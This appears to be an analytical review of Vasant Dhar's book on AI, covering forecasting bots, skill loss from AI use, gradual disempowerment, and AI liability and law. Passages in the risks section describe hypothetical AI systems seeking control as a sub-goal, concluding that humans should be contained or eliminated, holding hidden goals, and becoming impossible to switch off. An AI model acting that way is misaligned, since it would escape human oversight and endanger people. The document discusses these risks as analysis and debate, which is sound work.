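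Dhar has become more modest about what the bot is for. In *What Does it Mean to Be Human?*, he writes that it is not yet clear whether the bot will become good enough for everyone to trust its decisions. He sees a more obvious use in letting an analyst run many scenarios, such as different tariff regimes, for every company in the S&P 500. This use depends less on the bot being right about any one company, but somebody still has to choose the scenarios and check the spreadsheet.

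### Base rates and superforecasters

Dhar and Sedoc compare Damodaran to the "superforecasters" studied by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, a small group of people who predict events unusually well. One of their habits is to start with the base rate, or how often something happens in general. To estimate the chance of a recession next year, a superforecaster first asks how often recessions occur, while most people look first at the latest employment figures. The United States has had about 15 recessions in the past hundred years, so a reasonable starting point is 15%, which the forecaster can then adjust up or down based on the employment figures.

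In April 2025 Dhar and Sedoc suggested that language models might not yet have absorbed this kind of reasoning, because examples of it are rare. That was a fair doubt at the time. Even in October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better.)

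The gap between AI and the best human forecasters has since nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports results from its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On August 20, 2026, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and bots held three of the top five places. De Neufville (2026), who has been working with an AI forecasting company, reports these standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and withdraws his judgment of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

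The forecasting platform Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison. In spring 2026, 173 bots, most of them built by outside competitors, forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in the following round the professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. People still took the top four individual places, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the tie depends on knowing which bots to pick.

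These results make it hard to argue that machines cannot reason as superforecasters do. They are weaker evidence that machines can frame a question. A typical Metaculus question is how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a given quarter, and somebody has already decided that this is worth asking and how to settle it. Damodaran had to work out for himself that BYD's value might depend on hybrids. The contests also resolve within months, whereas it can take years to find out that a valuation was wrong.

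### The bifurcation of humanity

Dhar predicts that AI will divide people into those it makes more capable and those who rely on it and lose skill. A model's answers are plausible but sometimes false, he argues, and people who know a subject can catch the errors and redirect the machine. They get more done and can move into neighboring fields. People who don't know the subject accept what they get because they can't tell a good answer from a bad one. They also skip the effort that would have taught them how, so they depend on the machine more the next time.

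Dhar told Baker that mediocre financial analysts will lose their jobs to tools like the Damodaran bot. An analyst who now writes one report every three months might produce ten a day.

He is less sure that experts can keep their advantage. In *Are You Obsolete?*, a column republished by QOSHE, he writes that his latest trading strategy took a couple of years to develop, and that a handful of talented data scientists could now do the same in a few days if they knew what to ask. He expects AI to learn to ask the right questions too, which he calls "just a matter of time", so deep knowledge may keep experts on the better side of the divide only temporarily.

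Dhar advises students to use ChatGPT as a sounding board and critic to improve their work, rather than have it do their assignments. He told The Motley Fool that he can feel his sense of direction weakening from relying on maps, so he sometimes finds his way without them.

Dhar also wrote the book without AI because he thinks he writes better than ChatGPT, wanted to express himself in his own style, and enjoyed the work. The investor David Gardner argues for using AI as a copy editor, which seems consistent with Dhar's reasoning. An author who has already worked out an argument loses little by letting AI find typos, and might learn something from its objections.

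### Who gains, and who learns?

The bifurcation argument combines a claim about who performs better with AI and a claim about what people can still do without it.

The best-known study of performance at work contradicts Dhar. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The weaker agents also seem to have learned from the tool, because those who had used it kept some of their gains during outages.

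Customer support suits novices working with AI, however, because the same problems recur, the assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, and the customer's response soon shows whether the advice worked. Running a business is more open-ended, and there the stronger performers can benefit more. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024), reports a randomized trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom received an AI adviser over WhatsApp. The adviser had no effect on average. Owners who had been doing well did about 15% better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because they brought it harder problems.

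Dhar's view of learning has better support. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems than those who practiced without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. Another group used a version that withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers' help. They did far better in practice than the students without AI, and about as well on the exam.

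Adults show a similar effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and they were not significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to score higher than those who had it write the code. They chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious developers may have learned more anyway. But the Turkish experiment, which assigned students to each version at random, also found that the kind of help matters.

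Experts may also lose skill when they work with AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced physicians at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the physicians found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. But these physicians already had the deep knowledge that should, on Dhar's argument, have put them among the people who benefit from AI.

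Together, these studies suggest that people are divided less by their expertise than by how they use the machine. The studies cover weeks or months, and none can show whether small losses of skill grow into a bifurcation of humanity. They do support trying to reason out an answer before looking it up, a habit Damodaran recommends in his slides for staying ahead of his bot.

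## What dangers and rules does the book set out, and how was it received?

Dhar's main fear is that machines will become the gatekeepers of more and more activities, and that people will lose power over their lives without deciding to give it up. Job applicants, for example, can't opt out of the software that screens their applications the way a student can choose to work without ChatGPT.

In the preface, Dhar writes that people are now told "the computer won't allow it" when they can't do something. He calls this process gradual disempowerment, and it can happen without anyone intending it. He told Baker that AI already screens CVs and increasingly conducts interviews. An employer with a thousand applications buys screening software because reading them all takes too long, and its competitors do the same. Dhar described the result to The Motley Fool as a "Huxleyan kind of world", a reference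 to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which people are too comfortable to notice that they are not free.

Computers refused requests long before modern AI, but usually by following a written rule that a clerk could look up and a manager could change. A neural network contains no such readable rule, so a rejected applicant may never learn the reason. Screening programs can also all make the same mistake, as driverless cars can. Suppose screening software wrongly rejects a good applicant 20% of the time. If ten employers use unrelated programs, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the same person is about one in ten million. If they all use one program that judges the person the same way each time, the chance is 20%.

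The trust heat map is little help here because it covers one kind of decision at a time. Even if each employer is right that the software makes fewer mistakes than a tired recruiter, applicants may still end up with nobody to appeal to.

In a 2025 paper also called *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why such a loss could be hard to reverse. Governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some influence over them. If machines do more of that work, institutions have less reason to care what people want. CV screening is only weak evidence for this argument, because employers are still run by people who could cancel the software at any time.

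### Between Hinton and LeCun

Baker asked about Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who warns that machines might come to control or even destroy humanity. Dhar contrasted him with Yann LeCun, another pioneer and an NYU colleague, whose view he summarized as "we'll figure it out", since nobody designs these machines to be evil. Dhar agrees with LeCun that the machines need not be malicious, and with Hinton that people may lose control of them anyway.

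The contrast is a little unfair to Hinton, whose argument doesn't require evil machines either. A system pursuing almost any goal can do better with more control over its surroundings, so it may seek control as a sub-goal.

Dhar made much the same argument in his 2023 paper. If people tell an AI to "save the planet", they don't know what sub-goals it will adopt, and it might conclude that humans are the greatest threat and should be contained or eliminated. He called this the alignment problem and said it was impossible to determine whether a machine's hidden goals match ours. "Impossible" is too strong. Researchers can test how a system behaves and examine its internal workings, though neither method can yet rule out a hidden goal.

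The preface traces this worry to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Wiener warned in 1960 that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

Hidden sub-goals and gradual disempowerment call for different precautions. Testing a system before release might catch a dangerous sub-goal, but it wouldn't stop people from relying too much on a well-tested program without one. A machine with a bad sub-goal can also do more damage if people have already put it in charge of hiring and lending.

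### Wealth and political power

Dhar also worries about the owners of AI. The preface notes that at Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, the heads of America's largest AI companies sat closer to him than his cabinet nominees did. Earlier tycoons typically dominated one industry, such as oil or steel. AI is useful in every industry, so Dhar expects the people who control it to gain power across the economy.

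He supports this by comparing John D. Rockefeller's fortune with those of Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. Rockefeller was worth $1.4 billion when he died, which Dhar puts in the low tens of billions after inflation, far less than either man has. But adjusting only for prices understates how rich Rockefeller was. His fortune was about 1.5% of US GDP in 1937, the year he died, and the same share today would be more than $450 billion. The preface gives no calculation to support Dhar's prediction that dozens of tycoons will be worth trillions.

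A technology that every industry uses doesn't automatically give its owners power over all of them. Electricity didn't give its owners that power, partly because governments regulated the utilities. An AI company's power over its customers depends on how easily they can switch to a competitor. The worry about political power is stronger, because a few very rich people can influence the rules for AI even while their companies compete with each other.

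### Restrictions, obligations and rights

The book's last chapter is called "Governance: Will We Govern AI or Will AI Govern Us?". Dhar told Baker that it is organized around three areas.

**Restrictions** concern what machines may do at all. Dhar asks whether a robot should be allowed to come to someone's home and arrest them for not paying taxes. The question remains even if the robot has the right person and the right tax bill, because a human officer can notice that the debtor is ill or refuse an unjust order. A government that relies on human officers also has to keep their cooperation.

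**Obligations** are what a machine's operator owes the people who use it. A physician or therapist has a duty of care, and Dhar thinks something similar should apply to companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. He is especially worried about children between 10 and 16 who believe the machine cares about them. His example is Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot.

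Comparing chatbots to therapists makes a chatbot's duty of care seem easier to define than it is, because therapists may also have duties to other people. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) discusses users who planned bombings or other attacks with AI's help. OpenAI's founder had compared chatbot conversations to confidential talks with a therapist. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the lab, replied that confidentiality does not necessarily hold when harm is pending.

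To detect such a danger, the operator has to monitor private conversations. The day before the book came out, Dhar said on television that people who use chatbots for intimate content are "playing with fire" because of the personal data they hand over. A law that requires operators to watch for signs of danger therefore also needs to limit what else they can do with what they read.

**Rights** concern how much an AI agent may do in its own name. Dhar imagines an agent that runs a business so well that it carries on after the owner dies. He asks whether it could sign contracts, or hire and fire a board, and whether anyone could simply turn it off. In the preface, he also imagines an AI that manages a foundation, which would let rich people direct their money long after they die.

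Dhar suggests the corporation as a possible model for AI's legal status. A corporation can own property and sue without having feelings, so a legislature could settle whether AI may do the same without deciding whether it is conscious. But a corporation acts through people, whom a court can fine or jail.

Existing law covers part of Dhar's example. In the United States, software can form a contract, but the contract binds the person or company using the software. When the owner dies, the business passes to the heirs, who can switch the agent off. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person. The case is harder if the owner leaves a company with no human members and an operating agreement that requires it to follow the software. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American company law may permit this. Other scholars disagree because many states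 dissolve a company left without members.

Werbach's *Agents, Inc* develops the corporate model by proposing that AI agents be registered, much as companies are. Limited liability would be the incentive to register, though courts could still pursue the people behind an agent in some cases. Registration would make it easier to find out who is responsible for an agent, but limited liability would reduce what those people stand to lose.

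Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing for giving advanced AI basic private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts and own property. They reason that a machine that can gain from trading with people has less reason to fight them. One objection is that machines able to own property could grow rich, which could speed up the disempowerment Dhar fears.

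### Liability after harm

Dhar would generally rather make companies pay for the harm they cause than forbid products in advance. In *Why It's Time to Safeguard Against AI Liability*, an opinion piece for The Hill, Dhar (2023) called for an AI "Bill of Liabilities". He compared a harmful AI product to toxic waste, whose producer is liable for the damage. He argued that a credible threat of liability would make companies careful while leaving them free to experiment. He made the same case to Baker, and said that bans risk holding back innovation. He makes an exception for the arrest by robot, which he would probably forbid in advance because it concerns the kind of society people want, not innovation.

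In the 2023 article, Dhar was less opposed to advance regulation than this suggests. He also wanted rules on training data and a new regulator to oversee areas such as terrorism, money laundering and mental health. The pollution analogy supports advance regulation as well as liability, since American law generally requires a factory to get a permit before it discharges waste into a river.

A well-known weakness of liability is that it deters too little when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 billion sells a product with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. Spending $10 million to remove the danger would therefore benefit society but not the company. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, though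 few insurers would cover the full $100 billion.

Dhar's preferred remedy is even less suited to gradual disempowerment, the danger that worries him most. A court can compensate someone for an injury, but a person whom a machine correctly turns down for a job has no injury to show. Dhar told Baker that the first steps are to acknowledge the problem and decide whether existing agencies can handle it. He told The Motley Fool that it is mainly up to consumers to watch how they use AI. That is reasonable advice about chatbots, but employers, not applicants, choose the screening software.

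For more ordinary harms, courts are already doing some of what Dhar wants. Setzer's mother sued Character.AI, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, including those for product liability. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In another case, Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's screening software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies discriminating, but in 2025 a judge let him pursue age-discrimination claims on behalf of other applicants.

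These cases don't settle the question Dhar raised in his 2023 paper of when responsibility should fall on the maker of a model, the company that builds an application with it, or the user. The EU has partly answered it for defective products. Its new product liability directive, which member states must put into effect by December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person needn't prove that the manufacturer was negligent.

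Some American politicians have tried to stop the states from making their own AI rules. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) opposed a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. He was answering Kevin Frazier, who feared that differing state liability rules would hurt small developers and thought it too early to apply ordinary injury law to AI. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them, though not those that protect children.

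### Are there really no laws?

The preface says that no laws govern AI's use of data and that splicing someone's face into a pornographic video "isn't yet a crime", but both claims were wrong when the book appeared.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has covered personal data used by AI since 2018. In 2023 Italy's regulator used it to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, which is directly relevant to Dhar's gatekeepers. In many cases, the person can demand that a human review the decision.

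The EU's AI Act adds AI-specific rules. Since February 2025 it has banned some uses, including systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. Since August 2025 developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data. Stricter rules for high-risk uses, including recruitment software, were due in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027.

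Dhar is closer to the truth about the United States, which had no comprehensive federal privacy law when he was writing. It did have narrower laws on health records, children's data and, in Illinois, face scans. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. Copyright law applies too. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, although the judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. Dhar's 2023 article made the narrower, more defensible claim that no law had stopped companies from training models on freely available internet data.

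Virginia made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes in 2019. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act was signed in May 2025, six months before the book's release. It made it a crime nationwide to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including those made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Dhar's point holds if read narrowly, because the act punishes people for publishing a deepfake or threatening to, but not for making one of an adult and keeping it private.

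Dhar also told Baker that AI had no duty of care. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect about two weeks before the book's release, and California's followed in January 2026.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users they are talking to a machine | At the start and every three hours | Whenever a reasonable person might be misled; every three hours for known minors |
| Talk of suicide or self-harm | Operator must try to detect it and refer the user to crisis services | Operator must have a procedure for it, publish it and refer the user to crisis services |
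| Sexual content | No specific rule | Operator must take reasonable steps to keep it from known minors |
| Who can take the operator to court | The state attorney general | People injured by a violation |

These laws impose part of the duty Dhar wants, but they don't require an operator to act in the user's interest, as a therapist must. An operator can comply with both while its chatbot still encourages a lonely adult to spend all evening talking to it. Dhar is right that the law has gaps, but someone who read only the preface wouldn't know that some of these protections exist.

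### Reception

Most of the published praise comes from people connected to Dhar or from endorsements the publisher collected. Aswath Damodaran, who commends Dhar for seeing "shades of gray", is a colleague and the subject of a chapter. Scott Galloway, who wrote the foreword, says in the Business Wire release that the book will make readers smarter about AI, and tells them not to give AI "the keys to the castle". The book's editor at Wiley calls it urgent and necessary in the same release. Other endorsers include the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the technology company Infosys.

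A limited search found no reviews in newspapers, trade journals or academic journals. The investor David Gardner praised chapter 11, on governance. The newsletter Acronym, whose author had interviewed Dhar for an earlier article, recommended the book without criticizing it and focused on the heat map. It added the example of chatbots that simulate more empathy to attract users, which may also encourage delusions and so make the chatbots' errors more harmful.

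By May 2026, the book had 31 ratings on Goodreads, averaging 4.0 out of 5. Ten readers gave it five stars, 13 gave it four, seven gave it three and one gave it two. The sample is small and self-selected, and at least two reviewers received free copies. Three of the written reviews come from accounts with no other reviews, and one of those three closely resembles another reader's earlier review.

Several readers liked how clearly Dhar explains the technology to people without a technical background. One audiobook listener missed the charts and tables, which the narration doesn't always describe fully.

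The most substantial complaint is that the book leaves out current harmful uses of AI, such as in the surveillance and drug industries. The preface does mention the present harms of deepfakes, teenage depression and impersonation, but Dhar's best-known examples, the robot that arrests people and the business that outlives its owner, are about the future.

Readers disagreed about how hopeful the book is. One found it mostly optimistic, another called Dhar a realist, and a third found it frightening. The third quoted a passage in which Dhar compares AI to an alien species that people can no longer turn off "unless we turn off the electricity that powers it".
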